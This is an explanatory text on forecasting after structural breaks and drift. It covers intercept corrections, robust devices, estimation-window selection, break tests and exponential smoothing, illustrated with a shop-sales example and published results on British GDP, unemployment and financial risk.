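Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, studied a wider class of "robust devices", which replace the model's fitted mean and growth rate with averages of the latest observations. Averaging over a single period gives the differenced model, while averaging over the whole sample gives nearly the original model. In the AR(1) case, averaging over k weeks produces the same forecast as adding the mean of the last k errors, so the formula above also gives the resulting loss of accuracy. The devices reduce errors when the shift is large relative to the shocks.

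A robust device can work even if φ has changed. Once sales have settled, the average weekly change is zero, so the differenced forecast is unbiased with any value of φ. Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, tested this on a simulated series whose coefficient fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for five periods, which pulled its mean from 50 down towards 17. They differenced a model that kept the old coefficient and left out a relevant variable. Over ten one-step forecasts, the differenced model had a root mean squared forecast error of 5.5, against 6.6 for the undifferenced model. Neither model could predict the break, and excluding the first forecast lowered the errors to 2.0 and 3.8. Without a break, the differenced model did slightly worse than a correctly specified model, at 1.0 against 0.87. Each comparison comes from a single random draw, so the exact sizes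 of the differences mean little.

### A wrong figure at the forecast origin

All these methods rely heavily on the latest observations, so errors in those observations can distort their forecasts. Suppose the shop overstates this week's sales by 30 units, perhaps because it counted a delivery twice. The last column of the table shows how much this error raises next week's forecast.

| Method | MSFE, no shift | MSFE, settled shift of 30 | Effect of the wrong figure |
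|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted AR(1) | 100 | 325 | +15 |
| Naive forecast | 133 | 133 | +30 |
| AR model fitted to the changes | 125 | 125 | +22.5 |
| AR(1) plus the last error | 200 | 200 | +45 |
| AR(1) plus the mean of the last four errors | 125 | 125 | +22.5 |

Adding the last error magnifies the mistake, because the wrong figure enters the forecast once through φ and again through the correction. If nobody fixes the record, the following week's forecast is 15 units too low. A real one-off, such as a single bulk order that has no effect on later sales, causes the same errors.

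With only one unusual observation, a forecaster can't tell a level shift from a measurement error. Castle and colleagues point out that the two call for opposite responses. The forecast should move up to 130 if that is the new level, but stay where it was if 130 is a recording mistake. More frequent data and the way early figures are later revised can help tell the two apart, but usually only after a few periods. Waiting for a second or third high week before correcting the model reduces the risk of reacting to a mistake, but leads to a few more biased forecasts if the level has shifted.

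Data revisions can also create an apparent shift where none occurred. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, note that a model can fail because the forecaster estimates it on one version of the data and forecasts from another. For example, a shop may fit its model to sales after returns, but start each forecast from a latest figure that doesn't yet subtract them. Counts of Covid-19 cases and deaths had both real and apparent shifts. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the COVID-19 pandemic*, attribute the abrupt changes in these counts partly to new policies and partly to measurement errors and changes in definitions and testing.

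### British output and unemployment after 2008

In February 2008 the Bank of England expected a distinct slowdown in the British economy. Output then fell at an annual rate of about 9%, as Hendry and Mizon recount. Castle and colleagues used this recession to compare forecasting methods. They fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast year-on-year GDP growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to 2011. One of the models was a vector autoregression (VAR), which extends the AR model to several variables, in this case growth, inflation and the interest rate. The errors below are in percentage points, and a negative average means the forecasts were too high on average.

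| Method | Average error | Square root of MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| AR model | −1.13 | 1.65 |
| AR model plus the last error | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| VAR | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| Differenced VAR | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| Naive forecast | −0.11 | 1.61 |
| Robust device averaging two quarters | −0.06 | 1.35 |
| Robust device averaging four quarters | −0.09 | 1.80 |

The VAR gave some of the worst forecasts, but differencing it without changing its coefficients gave some of the best. The naive forecast removed almost all the bias but was barely more accurate overall than the AR model, probably because year-on-year growth changes gradually, since each figure shares three of its four quarters with the one before. As growth fell, the naive forecast was always a quarter behind, whereas the corrected AR model projected part of the latest fall into the next quarter. Averaging over four quarters made the lag worse.

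For quarter-on-quarter growth, which has no such overlap, the naive forecast reduced the square root of the AR model's MSFE by 29%, nearly as much as the 31% reduction from adding the last error. The best method therefore depends on whether the series has settled at its new level, as in the shop example, or is still moving.

Hendry and Mizon found a similar gain with a simpler AR(1) model of GDP growth, fitted to data from 1989 to 2007. Differencing the model halved its root MSFE over the first five quarters of the crisis, although the differenced model's errors had been about 60% larger than the original's on pre-crisis data. Castle and colleagues' comparison may slightly overstate the devices' benefit, because it uses GDP figures as they stood in July 2011. Forecasters in 2008 had only early estimates, and a correction would have carried the errors in those estimates into the forecasts.

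Corrections made forecasts of British unemployment worse over nearly the same period. Castle and colleagues fitted four models to annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast the years 2009 to 2014. Adding the last error raised the square root of the MSFE by 22% to 43% across the four models, for example from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points for a VAR. The formula for k = 1 gives an increase of 41% when there is no shift, so these increases are about what we should expect from correcting a model unnecessarily, though six forecasts are too few to measure the effect precisely.

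Unemployment hardly shifted in the recession, rising from 5.5% to only 8% while output fell by 6%. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in output had taken it from 7% to 10%. The models predicted unemployment from the difference between the real interest rate and the growth rate, and Castle and colleagues suggest that the collapse in growth and the cuts in interest rates largely cancelled out. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944 to 1949 and 1975 to 1980, robust devices forecast it more accurately than the uncorrected models. Nobody could have known in 2008 that GDP forecasts would need correcting and unemployment forecasts would not. Castle and colleagues leave open how to choose between the methods.

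### Old shifts that still cause errors

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) show in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* that a shift can also cause systematic errors long after it happens. They separate direct shifts, in which the constant changes, from induced shifts, in which a change in φ moves the mean. A common repair for either is to add a step indicator, a variable that equals one before the shift and zero afterwards. It gives each period its own mean but keeps the same φ for both. This works for a direct shift, but after an induced shift φ is wrong, which matters most while sales are still far from their new mean.

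Suppose the shop's constant stays at 50, but φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because more customers come back each week. The long-run mean rises from 100 to 250, and after five weeks average sales have reached 201. The best forecast for the next week is 211. A model with the correct new mean and the old φ forecasts 225, because a φ of 0.5 implies that sales close half of the remaining gap to the mean each week, when they actually close a fifth. Differencing that model gives 207, because the forecast starts from current sales and adds half of the latest weekly rise.

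Castle and colleagues propose a repair in two stages. Software first searches for step indicators at every possible date. The forecaster then multiplies each indicator found by the previous value of the series, so that φ can change on the same date, and keeps only the statistically significant terms. In a model of British unemployment fitted to data up to 2009, adding ordinary step indicators reduced the square root of the MSFE for later forecasts only from 0.67 to 0.65 percentage points. Letting φ change in 1974 reduced it to 0.40, because ignoring that change had distorted the estimated persistence even 35 years later.

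In a model of wage growth, the same two-stage method reversed only part of the loss of accuracy caused by step indicators. The square root of the MSFE for 2010 to 2018 was 1.89 percentage points with no allowance for breaks, 3.36 with step indicators and 2.59 with the two-stage method. It was 1.68 for a plain AR(1) model that ignored every break. As the previous section showed, unmodelled shifts push the estimate of φ towards 1. An AR(1) model with φ near 1 forecasts much like the naive method, so its poor description of the past did little harm to its forecasts.

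Castle and colleagues also simulated series of 45 observations with two breaks, the second five observations before the forecast origin. Differencing the models reduced one-step errors substantially in about half the cases. The differenced version of the two-stage model was never the worst choice, but differencing a model that was already correct often made it less accurate.

### Forecasting without explaining

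These methods can forecast accurately without explaining the change. The shop can't learn from a naive forecast of 130 why sales rose, or what would happen if it raised its prices. Economists build models partly to answer such questions, and they are uncomfortable when a method with no economic content forecasts better.

Castle and colleagues reply that the fitted models are still necessary, because the best devices use those models' coefficients. Their results for year-on-year GDP growth support this. The corrected AR model scored 0.98 and the naive forecast, which has no fitted coefficients, scored 1.61 (lower is better). The support is weaker for quarter-on-quarter growth, where the naive forecast came within 4% of the best method.

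Hendry and Mizon also argue that forecast accuracy is a poor test of whether a model is true, because a wrong model can forecast well while the mean is stable and even a correct one fails when the mean shifts. Differencing a model does not change its coefficients, so the policy conclusions drawn from them stay the same.

They concede that this advice may no longer be useful, depending on what caused the shift. If the shop's sales rose because it won a large customer, its other customers probably respond to discounts as before. If sales rose because a cheaper rival closed, customers may now care less about discounts.

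## How much history to use when the process has changed

A forecaster who refits a model after a structural break has to choose an estimation window, the stretch of past observations used to fit the model. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that the window that gives the most accurate forecasts can include data from before the break, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened.

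### The trade-off for a shifted mean

Suppose a shop's weekly sales vary independently around a mean, with a standard deviation of σ, and the mean has shifted by δ. The forecast is the average of the last n weeks, of which v₂ come after the shift and v₁ before it. Next week's shock contributes σ² to the MSFE, and sampling error in the average contributes σ²/n. The old weeks also pull the average towards the old mean by δv₁/n, and the square of this bias makes up the rest:

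MSFE = σ²(1 + 1/n) + δ²(v₁/n)²

Each extra old week lowers the sampling error and raises the bias. To find the best balance, let s = v₁/n be the share of old weeks in the window. Then 1/n = (1 − s)/v₂, and the MSFE becomes σ² + σ²(1 − s)/v₂ + δ²s². This is lowest when:

s = σ²/(2δ²v₂)

If 2δ²v₂ is no larger than σ², the formula gives a share of 1 or more, and the forecaster should use the whole history.

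For example, let σ be 10, with ten weeks of sales since the shift and 90 from before it.

| Window | Old weeks included | MSFE, no shift | MSFE, shift of 3 | MSFE, shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 22 weeks | 12 | 104.5 | 107.2 | 134.3 |
| 100 weeks | 90 | 101 | 108.3 | 182 |

After a shift of 10 units, the best window is 5% old data, or about half a week, so the forecaster may as well discard all the old data. After a shift of 3 units, the best window is 56% old data, or about 12 weeks. For a shift of this size, even the whole history does better than the ten recent weeks alone, and for shifts below about 2.4 units, the whole history is the best window.

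The rule is simpler if the only choice is between the whole history and the recent weeks. The whole history has the lower MSFE when δ² is less than σ²(1/v₁ + 1/v₂). This bound is the variance of the natural estimate of δ, which is the difference between the averages before and after the shift. Old data therefore help as long as the shift is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, which is 3.3 units here. An estimated shift usually has to be at least about two standard errors, or 6.5 units, to be statistically significant. A true shift between 3.3 and 6.5 units is large enough to justify discarding the old data, but a test will miss it more often than not.

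Pesaran and Timmermann extend the analysis to regressions with several explanatory variables and find that the case for using old data is stronger when the variance has risen since the break. If the shop's sales had a standard deviation of 5 before a shift of 3 units, using the whole history would give an MSFE of 107.6. With a standard deviation of 20 before the shift, the MSFE would be 111, and it would be better to use just the ten recent weeks.

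These results assume that past shocks don't affect the explanatory variables. That rules out AR models, so Pesaran and Timmermann studied those by simulation.

### Testing for a break

A forecaster needs to know the date and size of the break to apply the formula. The oldest standard test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. The forecaster fits one model to the whole history and then separate models to the data before and after that date. If the separate models reduce the squared errors by more than chance would explain, the test indicates a break. For the shop, the test amounts to dividing the difference between the two averages by its standard error of 3.3. At the 5% significance level, it detects a shift of 10 units about 85% of the time and a shift of 3 units about 15% of the time. The test isn't valid if the forecaster picked the date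 because sales seemed to jump there.

The CUSUM test can be run without specifying when the change happened. Each week the forecaster fits the model to all the data so far, forecasts the next week and adds the error to a running total. While nothing changes, positive and negative errors tend to offset each other. After a level shift the errors mostly have the same sign, so the total moves steadily away from zero until it crosses a boundary, which signals a change. After a long history, the total takes time to reach that boundary. With the usual 5% boundary, the shop's total would have to reach about 28 standard deviations by week 100, and ten weeks at a level 10 units higher would add only about 9.5 standard deviations.

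Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method in 1998 that searches for several breaks at unknown dates. It compares the possible ways of dividing the history into segments and keeps the break dates that give the smallest sum of squared errors. Each segment must contain enough observations to fit the model, so the method can't find very recent breaks. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) report in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* that tests of this kind typically don't look for breaks in the last 5% to 15% of the sample. With 100 weeks of sales and a limit of 15%, a shift ten weeks ago is too recent to find.

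A test at the 5% level wrongly reports a break in one stable series out of 20, and running it every week makes a false alarm much more likely. Tests designed for continuous monitoring use wider boundaries to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at the chosen level, but this makes them slower to detect real breaks.

### What a wrong date costs

The usual response to a detected break is to fit the model only to later data. How well this works depends on the estimated date of the break. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, each series depended on its own previous value and on the previous value of a second variable. When a large change in the second variable's coefficient came at observation 75 of 100, the Bai–Perron method placed it at observation 62 on average.

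If the shop dates the shift 13 weeks too early, it averages 23 weeks of sales instead of ten. For a shift of 10 units, this raises the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) from 110 to 136. For a shift of 3 units, the same mistake improves the forecast, because 23 weeks is close to the ideal window. If the shop dates the shift five weeks too late, it averages only five weeks of sales, and the MSFE is 120 whatever the size of the shift.

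Small breaks are also harder to date. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, when the break came at observation 25, the average estimate was 24 for a large break and 16 for a small one. The average for the small break was low because the method had trouble finding any break in many of the simulated histories.

### Choosing a window by its past accuracy

A forecaster can use cross-validation to choose a window without estimating the break date. The forecaster sets aside the last part of the history, perhaps 25 weeks, for testing. For each possible starting date, the forecaster fits the model to data from that date up to the week before each test week, forecasts the test week and records the squared error. The real forecast then uses data from the starting date with the lowest average error onward.

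The length of the test period is hard to choose. A long test period includes weeks from before the break, so it favours windows that suited the old process. If the period is short, chance largely determines which window has the lowest error. Even 25 squared errors are far too few to distinguish a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of 107 from one of 108.

Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed averaging the forecasts from every window above some minimum length, which avoids having to choose one window. The table compares this with the other methods in their simulations, for a history of 100 observations in which the process changes 25 observations before the forecast origin. Each figure is the MSFE divided by that of a model fitted to the whole history, so lower is better. In the last column, only the standard deviation of the noise changes, from 1 to 4.

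| Method | No change | Coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | Coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | Noise rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data after the break, true date | – | 0.750 | 0.369 | 1.174 |
| Data after the break, estimated date | 1.017 | 0.863 | 0.400 | 1.207 |
| Best share of old data, estimated date and size | 1.017 | 0.876 | 0.429 | 1.191 |
| Cross-validation | 1.032 | 0.828 | 0.559 | 1.030 |
| Average over windows | 1.030 | 0.791 | 0.563 | 1.038 |

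Averaging was the most accurate of the methods a forecaster could use in practice when the change was small, but estimating the date of the change and discarding the earlier data did much better when it was large. The formula for the best share of old data should beat both in theory, but it did slightly worse than discarding the old data. It requires estimates of both the size and the date of the change, and errors in either affect the window it chooses.

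Cross-validation did poorly after the large change partly because of its settings. Pesaran and Timmermann reserved 25 observations for the test and required at least ten for fitting, so every candidate window reached back at least 35 observations, but only the last 25 came after the change. When the change came halfway through the history, cross-validation scored 0.493, almost as good as the 0.487 from discarding the data before the estimated date.

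When only the noise increased, using the whole history worked best. The coefficients had not changed, so all the old observations were still useful, and they were less noisy than the new ones.

When a history has several breaks, the oldest data can be more useful than data from the middle. If the shop gains a large customer and loses it a year later, sales from before the customer arrived resemble current sales more closely than sales from the year in between. None of these windows can include the older sales without also including that year, because each consists of consecutive weeks ending at the forecast origin.

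### Why averaging over windows works

In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick derive the exact mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of the averaging method when the mean shifts. Suppose the shop averages the forecasts from all windows between 10 and 100 weeks. With no shift, the MSFE is 101.7, barely worse than the 101 from the whole history. After a shift of 3 units, it is 106.6, lower than for any single window. After a shift of 10 units, it is 157, better than the whole history's 182 but much worse than the 110 from the recent weeks alone.

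The method beats each individual window after the small shift because it gives recent weeks more weight without ignoring older ones. The latest ten weeks appear in all the windows, and each receives 2.6% of the total weight. A week from 50 weeks ago appears only in the longer windows and receives 0.8%, while the oldest week receives about 0.01%. But the 90 old weeks together still receive 74% of the weight, so most of a large shift remains in the forecast as bias.

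Pesaran and Pick also simulated what happens when the forecaster has to estimate the break date. They used the Bai–Perron method on series of 100 observations and fitted the mean to the data after the last detected break. For shifts of up to three-quarters of a standard deviation, this gave a higher MSFE than averaging over windows, by 11% to 16% of the noise variance, or 11 to 16 units on the shop's scale. For shifts of a full standard deviation, it did better than averaging. A forecaster who knew the break date would already have done better than averaging at three-quarters of a standard deviation in most of the cases they calculated.

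They then applied the methods to weekly returns on futures for 20 stock market indices, up to November 2008. Averaging over windows gave a root MSFE about 3% lower than discarding data before the last detected break, and was significantly more accurate for eight or nine of the 20 indices, depending on the version. But using the whole history also lowered the root MSFE by 3%, and averaging did not significantly beat it for any index. Weekly returns are so noisy that the forecaster gains little from tracking changes in their mean. The shortest rolling window, 15 weeks, had the lowest average bias but was less accurate than the whole history.

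### Different weights for old and new data

A single window gives every observation inside it the same weight and every observation outside it none. If the forecaster knows the break date, weights that differ before and after it do better. For the shop, let the forecast be a times the average of the old weeks plus (1 − a) times the average of the recent ones. Its MSFE is:

MSFE = σ²(1 + a²/v₁ + (1 − a)²/v₂) + δ²a²

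The best value of a is:

a = (σ²/v₂)/(σ²/v₁ + σ²/v₂ + δ²)

After a shift of 3 units, the average of the 90 old weeks should get a weight of 0.50, so each old week counts for about 0.6% of the forecast and each of the ten recent weeks for 5%. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is then 105.0, compared with 107.2 for the best window. After a shift of 10 units, the old average gets a weight of 0.09 and the MSFE is 109.1, which is barely better than discarding the old data. With no shift, every week in the history gets the same weight.

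These weights are less sensitive than a window to a poor estimate of the shift's size. The estimate has a standard error of 3.3 units, so when the true shift is 3 it will often be close to zero or above 6. Weights based on an estimate of 6.3 give an MSFE of 106.8, and weights based on an estimate of zero give 108.3, the same as using the whole history. Both are below the 110 from using the recent weeks alone. An error in the shift's date is more serious because it puts observations in the wrong group. If the shop dates the shift 13 weeks too early, it gives 13 old weeks the high weight meant for recent ones.

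In 2013, Hashem Pesaran, Andreas Pick and Mikhail Pranovich derived optimal weights for past observations under both sudden breaks and continuous change. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, tested a version of these weights in simulations, and it performed well when only the mean of a series changed. They point out that the method requires independent errors and explanatory variables unaffected by past shocks, conditions that many economic and business series do not meet.

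### Reacting to breaks or hedging against them

A forecaster can wait for evidence of a break and then change the model, or always use a method that is less sensitive to breaks. Eklund and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their monitoring method runs a CUSUM test every period and uses the whole history until the test signals a break. It then waits for a few new observations, fits a second model to the data since the signal, and gradually moves all the weight to that model. The less sensitive methods include rolling windows of fixed length and averaging over all windows.

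In simulations with one level shift, the constant rose from 0 to 1.2 ten periods after monitoring began. Compared with using the whole history, a 20-period rolling window reduced the forecast error by 25%, averaging over windows by 16%, and monitoring with a 20-period transition by 5%. When nothing changed, the rolling window raised the error by 9% and averaging by 1%, while monitoring made no difference. Monitoring adapted slowly, partly because it treats the date it detects a break as the date the break happened, and so discards the observations between the two dates when it fits the new model.

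Eklund and colleagues then forecast 94 British and 97 American economic series one quarter ahead with AR(1) models. The table shows the average ratio of each method's root MSFE to that of a model fitted to the whole history. The version of monitoring in the table moves to the new model over 40 quarters.

| Series and forecast period | Monitoring | Rolling window, 40 quarters | Average over windows |
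|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1992–1999 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.918 |
| Britain, 2000–2008 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.903 |
| United States, 1975–1986 | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.032 |
| United States, 1986–1997 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| United States, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.952 |

Averaging over windows did best in every period except the first American one, when using the whole history did better than all three methods. In that period, averaging was significantly worse than using the whole history for 12 series and significantly better for none. The American series had fewer breaks. The Bai–Perron method, applied afterwards to the full data, found breaks in 33 British series but only six American ones. The American data also began in 1960, so the first forecasts had only 60 quarters of data to draw on, and shortening such a brief history reduces accuracy more than shortening a long one.

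The averages hide large differences between series. For one British series in the 1990s, the rolling window raised the root MSFE by 53%, while the worst result for monitoring was an increase of 5%. Monitoring may therefore suit a forecaster who cares more about avoiding a very bad forecast than about average accuracy. But Eklund and colleagues find its gains too small to recommend it. Like Castle and colleagues, they used revised data instead of the figures available at the time.

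### Windows for gradual change

With drift there is no break date to find, but there is still a best window. If mean sales rise by b units a week, an average over n weeks is too low by b(n + 1)/2, so its MSFE is:

MSFE = σ²(1 + 1/n) + b²(n + 1)²/4

The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is lowest when n²(n + 1) = 2σ²/b². With σ = 10 and growth of half a unit a week, the best window is nine weeks and the MSFE is 117. If growth is five times slower, at a tenth of a unit a week, the best window is three times longer, at 27 weeks, and the MSFE is 106.

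Inoue and colleagues study regressions in which all the coefficients drift smoothly. They prove that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the history, so the best window is four times as long when the history is eight times as long. This result assumes that a longer sample stretches the same path of coefficients over more periods, so the coefficients change more slowly per period. Finding another five years of sales records doesn't slow the drift for a shop, so its best window is still nine weeks.

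The best window depends on the current coefficients, which the forecaster doesn't know. Inoue and colleagues' method starts with a Bai–Perron test and uses the whole history if the test finds no evidence of change. Otherwise it proceeds as follows:

- Use cross-validation to choose an initial window.
- Fit a regression to that window in which each coefficient follows a straight line over time. The end of each line is an estimate of the coefficient at the forecast origin.
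- Make a forecast from these estimates.
- Refit the ordinary regression on different window lengths and choose the one whose forecast comes closest.

The straight lines reduce the lag caused by drift, but they are noisier than ordinary estimates, so the method uses them only to choose the window. It also applies one window to all the coefficients. If the price coefficient changes quickly and the seasonal coefficients barely change, no single window suits both.

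Inoue and colleagues tested the method on US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014, against a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth one quarter ahead, it often reduced the root MSFE, by 1.3% to 7.7%. For inflation, it rarely beat the fixed window at short horizons. Tests showed that coefficients were unstable in the output models but stable in the inflation models, so the method had less to correct for inflation. It also did less well in the recession of 2007 to 2009, which they attribute to an extreme observation. The method assumes smooth change and cannot distinguish a one-off collapse from a lasting one.

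*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the method to forecasts based on common factors, a few series that summarize the movements of hundreds of others. The forecaster has to estimate the factors too, so a window that is too short or too long distorts the predictors as well as their coefficients. Djogbenou's criterion accounts for both errors.

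In Djogbenou's simulations with 100 series and 100 periods, the new method's root mean squared forecast error was 0.46 times that of using the whole history when the process changed suddenly halfway through, compared with 0.55 for Inoue and colleagues' method. The ratios were 0.57 and 0.69 when the process changed smoothly, and 1.02 and 1.01 when it didn't change. The gains were large partly because the simulated changes were large. In the sudden case, the factor's coefficient tripled and the constant rose from 1 to 5, while the shocks had a standard deviation of 1. Djogbenou reports no results on real data.

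### The longest window that still fits

A forecaster can look for the longest window that is consistent with recent data, instead of estimating the best one. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) presents such a method, which banks and investors can use to forecast how much they could lose on a bad day.

The method compares each candidate window with every shorter one. To compare 100 weeks of the shop's sales with the latest ten, for example, the forecaster calculates how much worse the 100-week average fits those ten weeks than their own average does. For squared errors, this difference is the squared gap between the two averages. If it exceeds a threshold, the method rejects the 100-week window. The forecaster uses the longest window that passes all its comparisons.

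The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which measures how much an average varies by chance. The forecaster draws ten weeks at random from the latest ten, allowing repeats, calculates their average and records how badly it fits the original ten weeks. The forecaster repeats this several hundred times and sets the threshold at the value that 90% of the results do not exceed. For the shop, this is a gap of about 5.2 units between the two averages. After a shift of 10 units, the expected gap is 9, and the comparison rejects the whole history about nine times in ten. After a shift of 3 units, the expected gap is 2.7, and it does so about one time in five. The comparison therefore usually leads to the same choice as the trade-off formula about whether to keep the old data, and it doesn't require an estimate of the break date.

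The forecaster chooses the 90% level, and a different level would lead to different windows. A long window also has to pass many overlapping comparisons, so the chance of wrongly rejecting it can be well above 10%. Li and colleagues prove that the method rejects windows containing a large enough break when there are many observations on both sides of the break. Their proof doesn't cover how quickly the method reacts to a break only a few days old.

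They applied the method to daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and forecast two measures of risk. Value-at-Risk is the level that losses should exceed on only a stated small share of days, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. They scored the two forecasts together, and lower scores are better. The last three columns cover the 2008 financial crisis, the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the 2025 American tariffs.

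| Window | 2006–2025 | Financial crisis | Covid-19 | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the new method | 2.264 | 3.251 | 4.050 | 2.312 |
| 250 days | 2.357 | 3.663 | 4.175 | 2.389 |
| 500 days | 2.412 | 3.832 | 4.106 | 2.404 |
| 750 days | 2.417 | 4.041 | 4.222 | 2.302 |
| Whole history | 2.445 | 4.178 | 4.141 | 2.329 |

Over the full period, the new method scored 4% lower than the best fixed window and 7% lower than the whole history. In the financial crisis, shorter windows were consistently better because the data began in 2005 and the years before the crisis had been calm. In the two later episodes, the whole history did better than the 250-day window. The 750-day window had the best score during the tariff episode, slightly ahead of the new method. The longer windows probably did well because they still contained losses from earlier turbulent periods, which the latest 250 days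 did not.

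## Exponential smoothing and models that update with every observation

When a process drifts, for example because a few customers leave each month, it has no break date at which to start an estimation window. Exponential smoothing handles drift by revising its estimate of the level after every observation and giving older observations steadily less weight.

### Updating the level week by week

Simple exponential smoothing uses a single number, the level, as the forecast for every future week. When a new sales figure arrives, the forecaster adds a fixed fraction α (alpha) of the latest error:

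new level = old level + α × (sales − old level)

Suppose a shop starts with a level of 100 and uses an α of 0.2.

| Week | Forecast | Sales | Error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 104 |
| 2 | 104 | 110 | +6 | 105.2 |
| 3 | 105.2 | 125 | +19.8 | 109.2 |

The final level is also a weighted average of the weekly sales and the starting level: 0.2 × 125 + 0.16 × 110 + 0.128 × 120 + 0.512 × 100. In general, sales from i weeks before the latest week get a weight of α(1 − α)ⁱ.

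The shop needs to store only the current level, which mattered when storage was expensive. Gardner's (2006) research review, *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to Robert Brown, an analyst who developed it for the US Navy in 1944 to track submarines with a mechanical computing device. The Navy adopted it for its inventory systems in the 1950s because it required less data storage than moving averages.

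After a level shift, the bias shrinks by a fraction α each week. With an α of 0.2, a jump of 30 units leaves a bias of 9.8 units after five weeks and 3.2 after ten. If the series grows steadily by b units a week, the forecast settles at b/α units too low, because at that gap the weekly correction equals the weekly rise. With the same α, growth of two units a week leaves the forecast 10 units too low.

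### How much weight the latest week should get

The best forecast would be the average of the whole history if the level never moved, and the latest observation if there were no noise. Most series have both a moving level and noise, and in 1960 the economist John Muth worked out the best α for one such case.

As Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, recounts, Milton Friedman had used an exponentially weighted average of past incomes to estimate people's permanent income. Muth looked for a process that would make this average the best forecast. He found one in which the level follows a random walk and each observation adds independent noise to it. The best α depends only on q, the variance of the level's changes divided by the variance of the noise:

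α = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2

Suppose the noise in the shop's weekly sales has a standard deviation of 10 units. If the level typically moves by 1 unit a week, q is 1/100 = 0.01 and the best α is about 0.10. If it typically moves by 5 units, q is 25/100 = 0.25 and the best α is about 0.39, which gives old data much less weight.

| Share of the total weight | α = 0.10 | α = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest week | 10% | 39% |
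| Latest four weeks | 33% | 86% |
| Everything more than ten weeks old | 37% | 0.7% |
| Everything more than a year old | 0.6% | Almost none |

The next table shows the cost of using the wrong α, measured by the MSFE one week ahead.

| Forecast | MSFE, level moves by 1 unit | MSFE, level moves by 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with α = 0.10 | 111 | 243 |
| Smoothing with α = 0.39 | 126 | 164 |
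| Naive forecast (α = 1) | 201 | 225 |
| Average of the last 100 weeks | 135 | 947 |

Reacting too slowly is the worse mistake here. It raises the MSFE by 48% when the level moves quickly, while reacting too fast raises it by 14% when the level moves slowly. According to the demand-forecasting chapter *Exponential smoothing*, values of α up to about 0.2 typically work well for product demand. By Muth's formula, an α of 0.2 suits a q of 0.05, which for the shop means the level moves by about 2.2 units a week.

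Muth assumed an infinitely long history. Gardner cites later work by Satchell and Timmermann, who derived the exact weights for a finite history and found that exponential weights still do well unless q is exceptionally small.

### The same forecast from an ARIMA model

Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. This week's sales equal last week's level plus this week's error, or yₜ = levelₜ₋₁ + eₜ. Subtract the same equation for the week before. Since the level rose by αeₜ₋₁ in between, the result is:

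yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = eₜ − (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = −(1 − α), so α = 0.39 gives θ = −0.61. (SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* gives the same result but defines θ with the opposite sign.) The model forecasts next week's sales by adding the predicted change, −(1 − α)eₜ, to this week's sales. The total is levelₜ₋₁ + αeₜ, the new smoothed level.

Muth's formula follows from the same equation. In his model, the weekly change in sales is the change in the level, plus this week's noise, minus last week's. Neighbouring changes share one week's noise with opposite signs, so their correlation is −1/(q + 2). In the ARIMA(0,1,1) model, the correlation is −(1 − α)/(1 + (1 − α)²). The two correlations are equal when α²/(1 − α) = q, and solving for α gives the formula. Lang points out that Herman Wold's 1938 thesis on stationary time series already contained Muth's result as a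 special case.

ARIMA models as a class therefore adapt no more slowly than exponential smoothing. Only those with a fixed mean adapt badly, such as the AR(1) model that kept pulling the shop's forecasts back to 100.

Letting the level move makes forecasts somewhat less accurate if the mean is fixed. Suppose the shop's sales follow an AR(1) process with φ = 0.5 and shocks with a standard deviation of 10. Without a shift, exponential smoothing has an MSFE of 119 at the best α, which is 0.5, and the fitted AR(1) model has an MSFE of 100. Once sales have settled after a shift of 30 units in the mean, the AR(1) model's MSFE is 325, while that of exponential smoothing is still 119.

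The demand-forecasting chapter *ARIMA models* notes that forecasting competitions have not confirmed that choosing freely among ARIMA models works at least as well as simple exponential smoothing, even though the ARIMA family includes it. Gardner describes a simulation by Rob Hyndman that suggests why. Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process and chose among several ARIMA models using Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The chosen models had significantly higher squared errors than simple exponential smoothing because the criterion did not always select the right model.

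### Trends, seasons and occasional sales

To avoid lagging behind steady growth, Charles Holt added a trend in the 1950s. The forecast for next week is the level plus the trend, and the same error updates both:

new level = forecast + α × error

new trend = old trend + αβ × error

Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 2, α is 0.4 and β (beta) is 0.25. The forecast is 102, but the shop sells 112. The new level is 106, the new trend is 3, and the forecast for a year ahead is 106 + 52 × 3 = 262. If sales had been 102 as expected, the year-ahead forecast would have been 206, so one good week added 56 units to it.

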